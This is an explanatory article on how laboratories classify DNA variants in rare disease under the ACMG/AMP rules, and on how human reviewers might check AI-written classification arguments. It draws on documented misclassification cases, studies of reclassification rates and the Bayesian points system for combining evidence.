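# Human oversight of AI reasoning in rare-disease variant interpretation

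## How a laboratory decides whether a DNA variant causes disease

Variant interpretation is the part of medical genetics concerned with whether a particular difference in a person's DNA causes a disease. Geneticists call such a difference a variant, and they find it by comparing the person's DNA with a reference sequence, a standard copy of the human genome. Variant interpretation matters most in rare disease, where a single variant is often the whole explanation. Physicians have described about 7,000 rare diseases, according to the guidelines for UK laboratories, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024). Together these diseases affect about one person in 17 in the UK, and nearly 5,000 of the diseases come from variants in a single gene or region of the genome.

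Laboratories decide whether a variant causes disease by weighing evidence under published rules, and a qualified person signs the classification. Software has helped for years by scoring how likely variants are to be damaging. Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, can also read the scientific papers on a variant and write an argument for a classification. A human reviewer then has to accept, correct or reject that argument, which is hard without knowing what a sound one looks like.

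### From a blood sample to a short list

A hypothetical four-year-old has seizures and delayed development, and both parents are healthy. A doctor sends the laboratory a blood sample and a description of the child's symptoms. The laboratory reads either the whole genome or only the exome, the small part that codes for proteins, and a computer lists every place where the child's DNA differs from the reference genome.

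One genome contains 4.1 to 5 million variants, of which 40,000 to 250,000 are rare, according to *Clinical Variant Interpretation*, a lecture for the Mayo Foundation (Farris, 2026). That is far too many to read, so software filters them. It first removes common variants, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to explain a severe childhood disease. The usual reference for how common a variant is comes from gnomAD, a public database with DNA data from about 807,000 people. The software then prioritises variants in genes with a known link to disease, and among those the ones likely to have a large effect on the protein.

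The laboratory also uses the child's symptoms to filter variants, so the doctor's description is part of the evidence. The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, advises clinicians that fuller clinical information keeps the filter from discarding the true cause. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) write in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* that a laboratory can reasonably refuse to start without this information. Their document is the American professional standard, known as the ACMG/AMP rules after the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. Richards and colleagues also strongly recommend sequencing both parents alongside the child. If a disease needs only one altered copy of a gene, the laboratory can usually exclude a variant immediately when a healthy parent also carries it.

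Suppose all this leaves three candidates, and someone now has to classify the most interesting one. It is a missense variant, meaning that it swaps a single building block in a protein, and it is in a gene already known to cause seizures.

### The five classes

A laboratory assigns every variant it fully assesses to one of five classes. The classification always refers to a stated disease and inheritance pattern. It describes the variant, not the patient, so whether the variant explains a particular child's seizures is a separate question. Richards and colleagues insist that a laboratory should not call a variant pathogenic in one person and harmless in another merely because it doesn't explain the second person's illness.

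The certainties in the table come from Durkie and colleagues, and the uses in care from Richards and colleagues.

| Class | Intended certainty | What a clinician may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Above 99% that it causes the disease | Use it in decisions, where possible together with other clinical information |
| Likely pathogenic | Above 90% that it causes the disease | Use it in decisions when other evidence, such as a scan or enzyme test, also points to the disease |
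| Uncertain significance (VUS) | Between 10% and 90% | Keep it out of decisions, try to resolve it, and perhaps monitor the patient meanwhile |
| Likely benign | Above 90% that it does not cause the disease | Rule it out as the cause when other information agrees |
| Benign | Above 99.9% that it does not cause the disease | Rule it out as the cause |

These percentages are less exact than they look. Richards and colleagues called their 90% threshold arbitrary and acknowledged that most variants lack the data to support any numerical probability. They chose 90% over the 95% used in a cancer guideline because they judged that clinicians and patients would tolerate slightly more error. Under this threshold, a variant that only just qualifies as "likely pathogenic" has nearly a one in ten chance of being harmless.

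Clinicians use the two pathogenic classes to diagnose patients, assess the risk to healthy relatives and guide reproductive testing, as *Taming the genome* describes. They may also stop monitoring a relative who does not carry the variant.

The middle class, uncertain significance, is the widest and the hardest to handle. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current ACMG position on when to tell a patient about one, which depends on why the patient was tested. The laboratory should report the variant if it fits the patient's symptoms, but generally should not if the test was screening for a healthy person, because any given variant is then much less likely to cause disease. The child in our example has seizures and the variant is in a gene linked to seizures, so the laboratory reports it.

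The report should also name the tests most likely to show whether the variant causes disease, such as testing the parents or other relatives, analysing the patient's RNA, or measuring an enzyme. Expectations should stay modest, though. Roughly a third of reports from multi-gene tests include an uncertain variant, and 75% to 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign.

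American and British advice differs on what to report about variants of uncertain significance (VUS). Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend dividing them into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high and putting those terms on the report, so that clinicians can see which variants deserve follow-up. Durkie and colleagues allow the same split for internal use but want it kept off the report, and they would usually leave out an uncertain variant if no further evidence can be obtained. Two competent laboratories with the same evidence on our child could therefore send the family different reports.

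### What counts as evidence

The 2015 rules contain 28 criteria, each with a short code. The first letter is P for evidence that a variant is pathogenic or B for evidence that it is benign. The next letter or two give the criterion's original strength: P for supporting, M for moderate, S for strong, VS for very strong, and A for the one benign criterion that is sufficient by itself. The number only distinguishes criteria that share the same letters. For example, PM2 is a moderate criterion for pathogenicity. Laboratories may now apply many criteria at a strength other than the one in the code. The curator, who gathers and grades the evidence, decides which criteria the variant meets and combines their strengths, now usually as points, to assign the variant a class.

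**Population frequency.** People have two copies of most genes, so laboratories measure how common a variant is by counting gene copies rather than carriers. If a variant appears in more than 5% of the copies in a general population database, the laboratory applies criterion BA1 and classifies it as benign. A variant's absence from the databases is much weaker evidence that it causes disease, because most people carry several rare variants that have no effect. Absence meets criterion PM2, which Farris notes laboratories now give only supporting weight.

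**Prediction.** PP3 applies when computer programs agree that a change is likely to damage the protein. It counts once, however many programs agree, because many of them use the same data. Farris also puts PVS1, the most heavily weighted criterion, in this category. PVS1 covers variants expected to eliminate a gene's function, and it applies only where losing that function is a known cause of the disease. In *MYH7*, a gene involved in some inherited heart disease, a new variant that cuts the protein short would not count as pathogenic on that basis alone.

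**Functional studies.** PS3 covers laboratory experiments that show a variant is damaging, such as a test in which the altered form of the enzyme alpha-galactosidase does not work. Richards and colleagues trust such a result more when the enzyme comes from the patient's tissue than when researchers make it in a dish.

When several relatives have the disease and all of them carry the variant, the criterion PP1 applies. But relatives share long stretches of DNA, so this pattern shows only that something in the stretch containing the variant is inherited with the disease. The cause may be a different variant nearby.

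PS2, the criterion for new mutations, applies when a child with the disease has a variant that neither parent carries, and testing confirms that they are the biological parents. Everyone has about one new variant in the exome and about 100 in the whole genome, so a new variant may be unrelated to the disease. The evidence is strong when a child has the distinctive face and limb defects of Cornelia de Lange syndrome and a new variant in *NIPBL*, a gene linked to that syndrome. It is weaker when the child has developmental delay, which has many causes.

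The PP4 criterion applies when a patient's symptoms point to essentially one genetic cause. For example, skin cancers, pitted palms and jaw cysts together point to Gorlin syndrome. Seizures alone do not qualify, because variants in hundreds of genes can cause them.

Suppose the child's variant is absent from gnomAD (PM2, supporting), the programs predict damage (PP3, supporting) and neither parent carries it (PS2). With PS2 at full strength, one strong and two supporting criteria make the variant likely pathogenic. If the curator decides that seizures and delay fit the gene too loosely and lowers PS2 to moderate, the same evidence leaves its significance uncertain. No database can settle that choice, because it depends on a judgement about how well the child's symptoms match the disease.

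### Who does the work

The curator may use software. *Discovery of Causative Genetic Variants in Patients with Congenital and/or Developmental Anomalies*, an exome study, used commercial programs that score the ACMG criteria automatically. Durkie and colleagues want curators to classify variants independently of any published classification and to save their sources as an audit trail.

A second person then reviews the result. *Global Delivery of Foetal Sequencing*, a small survey of services that sequence DNA before birth, found that 94.3% of respondents had at least two reviews of each classification. Laboratory staff did the first review in 83.6% of cases but the second in only 41.1%. Otherwise, a clinical geneticist or a team meeting usually handled the second review. The second reviewer can reread the papers or read only the curator's summary of them, and these are very different safeguards.

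The referring doctor also judges whether the patient's features fit the disease. UK laboratories put this question to a multidisciplinary team, usually by email rather than in a meeting. The hospital programme in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* divides the work similarly. A second-pass reviewer scores the criteria, and the clinician who knows the patient best decides whether the variant fits.

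Finally, the laboratory director or an equivalent specialist signs the report and has legal duties for it. Richards and colleagues ask for a board-certified molecular geneticist or molecular genetic pathologist. The report names the variant, the gene, the disease and the variant's class, and sets out the evidence. The UK wording describes a pathogenic result as a "genetic diagnosis" of the disorder and a likely pathogenic one as "consistent with" that diagnosis.

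Laboratories share their conclusions through ClinVar, a free public archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. *Considerations for reporting variants in novel candidate genes* notes that laboratories, researchers, clinicians and patients all consult it. NHS laboratories in England must submit their conclusions to it. ClinVar's entries are submitters' opinions, and some are wrong. Two criteria in the 2015 rules, PP5 and BP6, originally let a laboratory count a reputable source's classification as evidence when the underlying data were unavailable. Farris lists both criteria as discontinued.

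ClinGen, the Clinical Genome Resource, is more selective. *ClinGen Variant Curation Interface Workshops* (Ritter, Mandell and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as a central resource of clinically relevant genetic knowledge. Before variants in a gene are classified, ClinGen assesses whether the gene causes a given disease at all. It also has expert panels, which adapt the general rules to one gene or disease and publish reviewed classifications. The panel for *BMPR2*, a gene whose variants can cause high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, had 16 members from nine institutions. *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* describes the four-step approval process the panel completed in February 2024. The panel's classifications meet the standard for recognition by the US Food and Drug Administration.

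ClinGen and the professional societies are preparing version 4.0, a successor to the 2015 rules. According to ACMG (2025), it keeps the five classes and bases the method on points. In April 2026, Mighton and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

### A score and an argument

Two different kinds of AI enter this process. The first, a variant effect predictor, gives a variant a numerical score. REVEL, which many expert panels use, combines 18 older tools into a single score between 0 and 1, and AlphaMissense is a newer program of the same type. Our child's variant would get the same score in anyone else who carried it. Researchers can run the program on thousands of variants whose class they already know and measure how often a given score is right. The rules also specify that the score counts under PP3 or its benign counterpart, BP4. Farris advises laboratories to pick one tool and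 stay with it, because the main temptation is to look for a program that gives the answer they want.

A language model asked about the same variant returns prose. It might write that gnomAD contains no carriers, that one paper reported the protein to be inactive in cultured cells, that another described two unrelated patients with similar seizures, and that the variant is therefore likely pathogenic. This is a model argument, and it can address every criterion at once. Each statement may be false, or true but irrelevant. For example, the cells may have been the wrong kind, or the two patients may have been cousins. A reviewer can judge a program's score by the program's past record, but has to trace each claim in an argument to its source.

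More material for such arguments is becoming available. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (2026) describes how ClinGen now offers its variant data in a form that AI systems can use directly.

### Why rare disease is hard

The underlying problem is a shortage of patients. The natural way to show that a variant causes disease is to compare how often it occurs in sick and healthy people, and this comparison counts as evidence under PS4 when the odds ratio exceeds 5. For most rare diseases, the number of healthy carriers is often zero, so the odds ratio can't be calculated and laboratories count individual patients instead, often only one. ClinVar holds more than 4 million different variants, and 78% of them have only one submitting laboratory each. Mighton and colleagues infer that most of these probably occur in a single known person. Patients whose ancestry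 is underrepresented in genetic research receive more uncertain results and fewer diagnoses.

Because there are few patients, there are also few papers, and these can be misleading. Richards and colleagues warn that researchers often report the same patient or family more than once, because groups collaborate or a family moves between clinics. A curator who treats two publications about one child as two separate cases counts the same evidence twice.

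A wrong classification is also hard to detect. If a radiologist misses a tumour, it grows and somebody eventually sees it. But if the laboratory wrongly blames this variant for our child's seizures, the seizures continue as everyone now expects, and the search for the true cause probably stops. A treatment specific to the genetic cause can sometimes test the classification, and Durkie and colleagues include a trial of such a treatment among the steps that can reclassify an uncertain variant. Many rare diseases have no such treatment. Corrections tend to come when a larger population database or another affected family supplies new evidence and somebody re-examines the classification. Disagreement from a second laboratory could also signal an error, but most variants in ClinVar have a classification from only one laboratory.

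## Harm from wrong and revised classifications

The best-documented errors in variant classification came to light because a family sought a second opinion, a mother asked for an old report, or a laboratory revised its own work. Other errors have probably gone unnoticed, so these cases are better evidence of how patients are harmed than of how often. Sometimes a laboratory wrongly identifies a harmless variant as the cause of disease and patients accept treatment they don't need, or it fails to recognise a harmful variant and the patient misses the right treatment. Reclassifying a variant can also harm people, even when the new classification is correct.

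### Treatment for a disease the patient did not have

After a 13-year-old boy died suddenly, doctors looked for an inherited cause that might threaten his relatives. They tested his brother and found a variant in *KCNQ1*, a gene linked to long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can be fatal. Doctors then tested the father's side of the family and gave more than 20 relatives the same diagnosis, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges of precision medicine*. The brother received an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, and it has since given him two unnecessary shocks.

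The diagnosis of long QT syndrome was wrong. None of the relatives who went to the Mayo Clinic for a second opinion had symptoms, and their electrocardiograms showed no sign of it at rest or on a treadmill. Michael Ackerman, a cardiologist there, and his colleagues then examined the dead boy's exome and concluded that he had died of a heart muscle disease with a different genetic cause, which none of his relatives shared.

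A reviewer could have objected at the start that the evidence came from the boy's living relatives, whom doctors had sequenced as surrogates for him, as Grens explains in *Genotyping "Surrogates" Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition*. A variant in his brother could not show what had killed him. The testing company's database listed the variant as the cause of a serious disorder, but a more modern database indicated that it was harmless, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine*. Normal heart tracings in so many carriers should have cast doubt on the older entry.

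This family may not be unusual. 40% of the patients who came to the Mayo Clinic with a long QT diagnosis left without it. The general error rate is probably lower, because people tend to seek a second opinion when they already have doubts.

The Mathes family's case is harder to judge. In 2015 Katy Mathes learned that she carried a variant in *BRCA2*, which the testing company, Myriad Genetics, classified as pathogenic. Harmful variants in this gene greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *A Genetic Test Led Seven Women in One Family to Have Major Surgery* (Dockser Marcus, 2019) reports that eleven of the thirteen family members who took the test had the variant. Seven women had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed, and Mathes and her sister also had double mastectomies. Mathes could not pick up her toddler for over nine months, went into early menopause, needed three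 more operations and gave up having a second child. In 2019 Myriad reclassified the variant as uncertain.

Nobody has established that this was a false positive, and the original classification may still prove right. Mathes told CBS News, in *After Cancer-Prevention Surgeries, Women Learn BRCA Gene Test May Have Been Wrong*, that her risk had gone from 84% to nothing, but her genetic counsellor's revised estimate was a 21% lifetime risk of breast cancer, which is still above average. Myriad did not call the variant benign, and six other laboratories still listed it as likely pathogenic in a public database.

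The problem was that the family drew great certainty from thin evidence. Melissa Cline, who manages a shared database of BRCA variants, told Dockser Marcus that the analysis relied heavily on a single 2011 paper. The paper indicated that the variant probably alters the protein, but Cline would also want evidence that the change affects how the protein repairs DNA. Rien Blok, who co-wrote the paper, stands by its conclusions and says the experiments meet the current standard. Myriad also knew of few carriers. Even in 2019, its database had only 38, 12 of them from this family.

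The 84% was also a general figure, given to everyone with a positive BRCA result whatever their variant. A reviewer in 2015 could have noticed the reliance on one paper and asked how many unrelated carriers there were. Mathes and her husband said they might have questioned the surgery if they had known that number.

Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, searched a laboratory's records for false positives involving hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500 and can kill young athletes. Of 94 variants that an expert-curated database listed as causes of the disease and that also appeared in DNA from 6,503 Americans, five were far too common to be strong causes of so rare a disease. Each of the five appeared in 2.9% to 27.1% of Black participants, compared with 0.02% to 2.9%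 of white participants.

The researchers then searched the files of a leading genetic testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory had told seven patients that one of two such variants, in the genes *TNNI3* and *MYBPC3*, was pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five were of African ancestry, and the other two had no recorded ancestry. Another six patients had received reports that called one of the variants uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

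The extent of the harm is unknown because the records do not show whether anyone recontacted the families. Nine of the 13 patients already had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so the error mattered most for their relatives. Relatives who carried the harmless variant could face years of heart checks and advice to give up certain sports, while the others could wrongly conclude that they were safe, although the true cause might still be in the family.

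The fault was in the control groups, the people without the disease whom researchers test for comparison. The original study of the *TNNI3* variant had 85 controls and that of the *MYBPC3* variant had 100, and neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. The *MYBPC3* variant is present in 1.57% of gene copies in Black Americans but only 0.0122% in white Americans. Among 100 white controls, who have 200 copies of the gene between them, the chance of finding the variant at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000122)^200, or about 2%, so it would almost certainly have looked absent from healthy people.

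Suppose 20 of 200 controls are Black. Those 20 people have 40 copies of the gene, so the chance of finding the variant among them is 1 − (1 − 0.0157)^40, or about 47%. The white controls raise the chance slightly, to roughly the 50% that Manrai and colleagues found in their simulations. A reviewer in 2005 had no large database to look up the variant in, but could have checked the size of the control group and asked who was in it.

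Corrections also spread slowly. In 2016 the expert-curated database still listed four of the five common variants as disease-causing, so anyone who relied on it could have repeated the mistake.

### A cause that the laboratory did not recognise

Amy Williams's son began having seizures at about four months old. In August 2006 his neurologist thought his history was consistent with Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy linked to variants in *SCN1A*. Doctors should normally avoid giving sodium channel blockers, a group of epilepsy drugs, to children with this syndrome. The neurologist still prescribed one, carbamazepine, because two other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain.

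In June 2007 Athena Diagnostics reported that the boy had an *SCN1A* variant of unknown significance. He kept taking carbamazepine at increasing doses and died in January 2008 after a seizure. His mother first saw the report in 2014, when she was considering a second pregnancy and sought genetic testing. In January 2015 Athena issued a revised report linking the same variant to Dravet syndrome.

Williams sued Athena and its parent company, Quest Diagnostics, in 2016. Her medical expert testified that Athena should have called the variant pathogenic in 2007, and that the boy would probably not have had the fatal seizure without carbamazepine. In 2020 the court ruled for the companies on the negligence claims without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Order and Opinion* gives several grounds:

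- **Causation.** Athena sent its report to the geneticist who had ordered the test, and he did not remember reading it. No evidence showed that the neurologist ever received it. The court therefore considered it speculation that a different class would have changed the boy's treatment.
- **The classification itself.** The court concluded that no reasonable jury could find that Athena had erred. Only one earlier patient had the variant, and nobody had confirmed that patient's paternity, which PS2 now requires before a variant counts as new.
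- **Time.** South Carolina bars malpractice claims more than six years after the alleged error, even if the patient discovers it later. Williams argued that this limit did not apply because Athena had made a clerical mistake by not updating its list of variants. The court replied that deciding whether the literature is reliable enough is a matter of professional judgement.

The science is less clear than the ruling, and it remains disputed whether the boy's report missed a positive result. In November 2006, Athena's internal list had a question mark beside the variant. By April 2009, Athena had marked it as disease-associated, citing unpublished data and a March 2007 paper. That paper appeared three months before the boy's report, and three of its authors worked at Athena. The laboratory director testified that Athena had waited for a 2010 paper that confirmed paternity, which is hard to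 reconcile with the 2009 list. However, most of the classification specialists who commented thought "uncertain" was appropriate in 2007, according to the genetic counsellor Robert Resta in The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess*.

A much more obvious fault in the 2007 report is Athena's statement that it could not interpret the variant because of an "absence of published studies" linking it to disease. Two papers had already described the variant in connection with Dravet syndrome, apparently in the same patient. A reviewer who searched for the variant could have corrected that statement without disputing the classification. A doctor treating a child with seizures would have learned far more if Athena had written that the variant had been described in one patient, whose paternity was unconfirmed. Resta argues that when a life-or-death treatment decision depends on a result, the laboratory should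 explain its reasoning in writing and perhaps telephone the doctor.

Variants that laboratories later upgraded are clearer examples of a missed cause, although the harm is harder to prove. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* (Slavin, Manjarrez and colleagues, 2019) describes 25 patients in southern California whose revised classification changed what doctors would recommend. Sixteen of these revisions were upgrades. Before the upgrades, women with harmful BRCA variants may not have considered preventive surgery or a targeted cancer drug. Patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited risk of bowel, womb and other cancers, may have missed having a colonoscopy every year or two. The researchers did not count how many patients actually suffered these consequences.

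Wedd, Gleeson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene variant*, interviewed 18 Australians, 13 of whom had a variant upgraded from uncertain to one of the pathogenic classes. One had developed two more cancers between the first test and the letter announcing the change. But eight of the 13 reported no major change in their screening or preventive surgery, often because their doctors were already acting on their personal and family history.

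Rick Garrison, a Texas firefighter, had a similar experience. BioSpace's *New Study Concludes That Genetic Testing Is Not as Final as We Thought* recounts that his doctors suspected something like Lynch syndrome and advised annual checks years before the laboratory upgraded his variant in 2018. The upgrade mattered more for his relatives, who could then be tested for it. A missed positive seems to do the most damage when treatment depends heavily on the genetic result, or when healthy relatives have no other warning.

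### When the class changes

Four of the people Wedd and colleagues interviewed had variants that were no longer classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. One barely remembered the original test. The other three were angry and found the change hard to believe. Two of them had already had preventive surgery and still had medical problems from it, including a difficult early menopause. One regretted telling her sister about the first result so quickly, because her sister then had surgery too. Another worried about losing her place in a clinical trial.

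A wrong classification can also affect whether people have children. One participant's niece had looked into IVF so that she could discard any eggs with the family's variant, and was horrified to learn that she might have done so for nothing. Mathes said that with the later information she would have had another child. Slavin and colleagues point out that some people decide against having children solely because a cancer-causing variant runs in the family. Such decisions are easy to miss when counting the harm from wrong classifications because they leave no record of an operation or hospital admission.

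*Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing* (Halverson, Connors and colleagues, 2020) found much less distress among 20 patients of a clinic in Tennessee. Only three said the reclassification had reduced their confidence in medical genetics. One woman had a double mastectomy after a likely pathogenic result in *TP53*, a gene linked to a severe inherited cancer risk, and learned the following year that her variant had been reclassified as uncertain. She and her husband were "pretty angry", but she still respected the laboratory for correcting itself.

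The two studies' results may differ because only six of the 20 American patients had a revision that called for different care, compared with 17 of the 18 Australians. Both studies may understate the distress, because fewer than half of the eligible patients took part, and Wedd and colleagues acknowledge that clinics may have hesitated to invite patients who had reacted badly.

Poor understanding may be a bigger problem than anger. Three of the American patients denied that their result had changed, although the clinic had written to each of them. An earlier study of inherited heart disease, which Wedd and colleagues cite, included a patient who wrongly stopped treatment after a downgrade. An uncertain variant may still be harmful, and someone with a strong family history may still need screening or medication.

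Patients sometimes aren't told when a laboratory revises a variant's classification. One woman interviewed by Halverson and colleagues was about to have a double mastectomy because of a pathogenic *BRCA2* result. Her niece then took a test at a different laboratory, which classified the same variant as uncertain. The niece's test prevented the surgery, because the woman asked her clinic about the discrepancy and learned that her own laboratory had also changed its classification but had not told the clinic.

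Each revision also affects the patient's relatives. The 25 patients in the Californian series had 150 living adult parents, siblings and children. On average, half of these relatives would carry the same variant, so about 75 people might have had too much or too little care. In one family, a *BRCA1* variant went from uncertain to likely pathogenic, then to pathogenic, then back to uncertain. Laboratories still disagreed about it in ClinVar, so relatives who used different laboratories could receive opposite advice.

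Patients can lose practical support as well. Mathes worried that her insurer would refuse to pay for follow-up operations now that she no longer had a high-risk result. Some patients belong to support groups for carriers of variants in a particular gene and no longer fit in once their variant is downgraded.

### How often classes change

The largest study, by Jacqueline Mersch and colleagues in 2018, covered 1.45 million people tested for hereditary cancer at one commercial laboratory. BioSpace reports that the laboratory reclassified 7.7% of its uncertain variants, 91.2% of them to likely benign or benign, and issued 59,955 amended reports from 1.67 million tests, or about one for every 28.

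Other studies report reclassification rates from a few per cent to about a third, largely because they count different things. *Observed frequency and challenges of variant reclassification in a hereditary cancer clinic* (2018) counts amended reports. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management of patients at risk for hereditary breast cancer?* counts patients, so one revised variant can add many people to the total. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* describes a deliberate re-examination of uncertain variants in patients with heart rhythm disorders, which naturally finds more changes than waiting for a laboratory to send an update.

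| Study | What the researchers counted | Share revised | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersch and colleagues | Uncertain variants in cancer genes | 7.7% | 91.2% down, 8.7% up |
| Slavin and colleagues | 1,816 variants in cancer genes, excluding benign ones | 17.3% | About 90% down |
| *Observed frequency and challenges of variant reclassification* | 1,103 reports from a cancer clinic | 3.6% | Mostly uncertain to likely benign |
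| *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance* | 459 patients with an uncertain or likely benign BRCA variant | 31.8% | 69 patients down, 77 up |
| *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance* | 53 uncertain variants in heart patients | 32% | Mostly down; 6% of the 53 rose to likely pathogenic |

Wedd and colleagues report that 3.6% to 12.4% of hereditary cancer variants are usually reclassified, based on five studies, including an Ontario series of BRCA variants. They estimate that roughly one revision in ten affects care. Revisions can also come in large batches. *Researchers Reclassify Hundreds of BRCA2 Variants Linked to Cancer* (2025) describes a single study that sorted thousands of uncertain *BRCA2* variants by whether they raise cancer risk.

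Downgrades from pathogenic are rare. Dockser Marcus reports a study of ten years of Myriad's data in which fewer than 1% of pathogenic variants moved to uncertain. The Basser Center, a cancer centre that responded to the Mathes story, says researchers have seen some BRCA variants so often that they can estimate each one's cancer risk directly. These include three variants common among people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, which the centre says will never need reinterpreting.

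If well-known variants are almost never misclassified, the errors must be concentrated among variants with few known carriers, such as the one in the Mathes family, so the average offers little reassurance to patients with those variants. The 1% also includes only the errors that somebody found. The rules allow a likely pathogenic variant nearly a one in ten chance of being harmless. The gap between these figures probably exists partly because most classifications are much more certain than the rules require and partly because many mistakes remain undiscovered.

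These downgrades are harmful because doctors are supposed to act on the pathogenic classes. A change from uncertain to benign usually does no harm to a patient whose doctor followed the rules, but by the time a pathogenic variant is reclassified as uncertain, the patient and relatives may already have had irreversible surgery. Of the 25 revisions that changed care in the Californian series, nine were downgrades, and four of those nine patients had never had cancer. Everything the doctors had recommended to those four was preventive, and much of it depended on the classification.

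Not all doctors follow the rules, however. Slavin et al. and Halverson et al. both cite evidence that some patients and doctors treat uncertain variants as pathogenic, and that some patients have had irreversible surgery as a result. Even an ordinary downgrade from uncertain to benign comes too late for these patients.

### Errors in classifications written by AI

None of the published accounts of these cases attributes the error to an AI system. The original classifications in the long QT, Mathes, Williams and Boston cases all date from 2016 or earlier, before laboratories could use a language model to write the argument, so they cannot show whether AI has made such errors more or less common. But AI tools could share some of the same weaknesses. The Federal Judicial Center's *Algorithms Based on Genetic Data* warns judges that many genetic prediction tools come from data on people of mainly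 European ancestry and work less well for others. A similar problem produced the Boston errors.

If an AI-written classification injured a patient, the cause could easily go unrecorded. In the Californian series, the median time to a revision was 3.55 years and the longest was over 20 years, so a mistake made in 2025 might typically be discovered in 2028 or 2029. By then the laboratory would probably have newer evidence and could honestly explain the revision as scientific progress, without anyone asking whether the original argument had been sound. A human would also have signed the report, and a reader could not tell from the evidence in it who or what had drafted the text.

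The Williams case shows how hard it is to reconstruct how a variant was classified, even when humans classified it. The family's lawyers received Athena's internal variant lists in January 2020, almost four years after the lawsuit began and more than twelve years after the report. Few patients will get such access, and it helps only if the laboratory kept a record of how it reached its decision.

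## How evidence is added up into a classification

Once a curator has decided which criteria a variant meets, and how strongly, the classification can be worked out by arithmetic. Richards and colleagues (2015) originally presented this step as a list of 18 combinations of criteria, such as one strong and two supporting for "likely pathogenic", and the curator looked for a match. *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) showed that 16 of the 18 combinations fit a single formula from probability theory, although the committee had not considered the formula when it wrote the list.

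### From odds to points

The formula is Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability, called the prior, with evidence to give a new probability. Here the prior is the chance that a variant is pathogenic before anyone has looked at the evidence. Tavtigian and colleagues use 0.10. They reason that a laboratory testing a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause. The figure also roughly matches measurements for several types of variant in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*. Under the classification rules, a variant that meets no criteria is uncertain, and the uncertain class begins at 10%, so a lower prior would contradict the rules.

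Each item of evidence has odds, meaning how many times more likely that evidence would be if the variant were pathogenic than if it were benign. Very strong evidence has odds of 350 to 1. Strong evidence has the square root of 350, about 18.7; moderate evidence has the fourth root, about 4.33; and supporting evidence has the eighth root, about 2.08. The roots reflect a pattern in the 2015 list, where two criteria of one strength can often replace one of the next strength up. Odds from separate items multiply, so two moderate items give 4.33 × 4.33, or about 18.7, the same as one strong item.

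The 350 is a modelling choice, not a measurement. Tavtigian and colleagues searched for values that would reproduce the published classes, and 350 does so for most combinations with any prior from 0.10 to 0.32. The curator multiplies the odds of all the items together and puts the result into the formula:

probability = (odds × prior) ÷ ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

A follow-up by Tavtigian and others, *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), replaced the multiplication with addition. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and benign evidence has the same values with a minus sign. Points are logarithms of odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by 2.08. Researchers can convert measured odds directly to points, as *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* does for comparisons of patients with healthy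 people. Odds of 10 to 1 come to about 3.1 points, which falls between moderate and strong.

The table applies the formula with a prior of 0.10. Its classes are those of the draft version 4 standard, as presented in Laner's 2026 talk, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*. The low, middle and high grades of uncertainty come from ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a set of software developers' notes on an earlier draft.

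| Points | Combined odds | Probability of being pathogenic | Class in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.053 | 0.6% | Benign |
| −1 | 0.48 | 5% | Likely benign |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Uncertain, low |
| 1 | 2.08 | 19% | Uncertain, low |
| 2 | 4.33 | 32% | Uncertain, middle |
| 3 | 9 | 50% | Uncertain, middle |
| 4 | 18.7 | 68% | Uncertain, high |
| 5 | 39 | 81% | Uncertain, high |
| 6 | 81 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
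| 8 | 350 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

The draft keeps the pathogenic thresholds of the 2020 system but changes the benign ones. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, used the 2020 thresholds, under which a variant needs −7 points or fewer to be benign. The draft requires only −4, because its writers accept a 1% chance of disease in that class instead of 0.1%. Some researchers also set a different threshold for likely benign. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* treats −1 point as uncertain. Two laboratories could therefore agree on every item of evidence about a variant and still classify it differently.

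### What one point can do

For the four-year-old with seizures, the new mutation (PS2, at full strength) adds 4 points and its absence from gnomAD (PM2) adds 1. Five points correspond to odds of 39, and the formula gives a probability of 3.9 ÷ 4.8, or 81%, so the variant is of uncertain significance. The predicted damage (PP3) adds a sixth point, which raises the odds to 81 and the probability to 90%, making the variant likely pathogenic.

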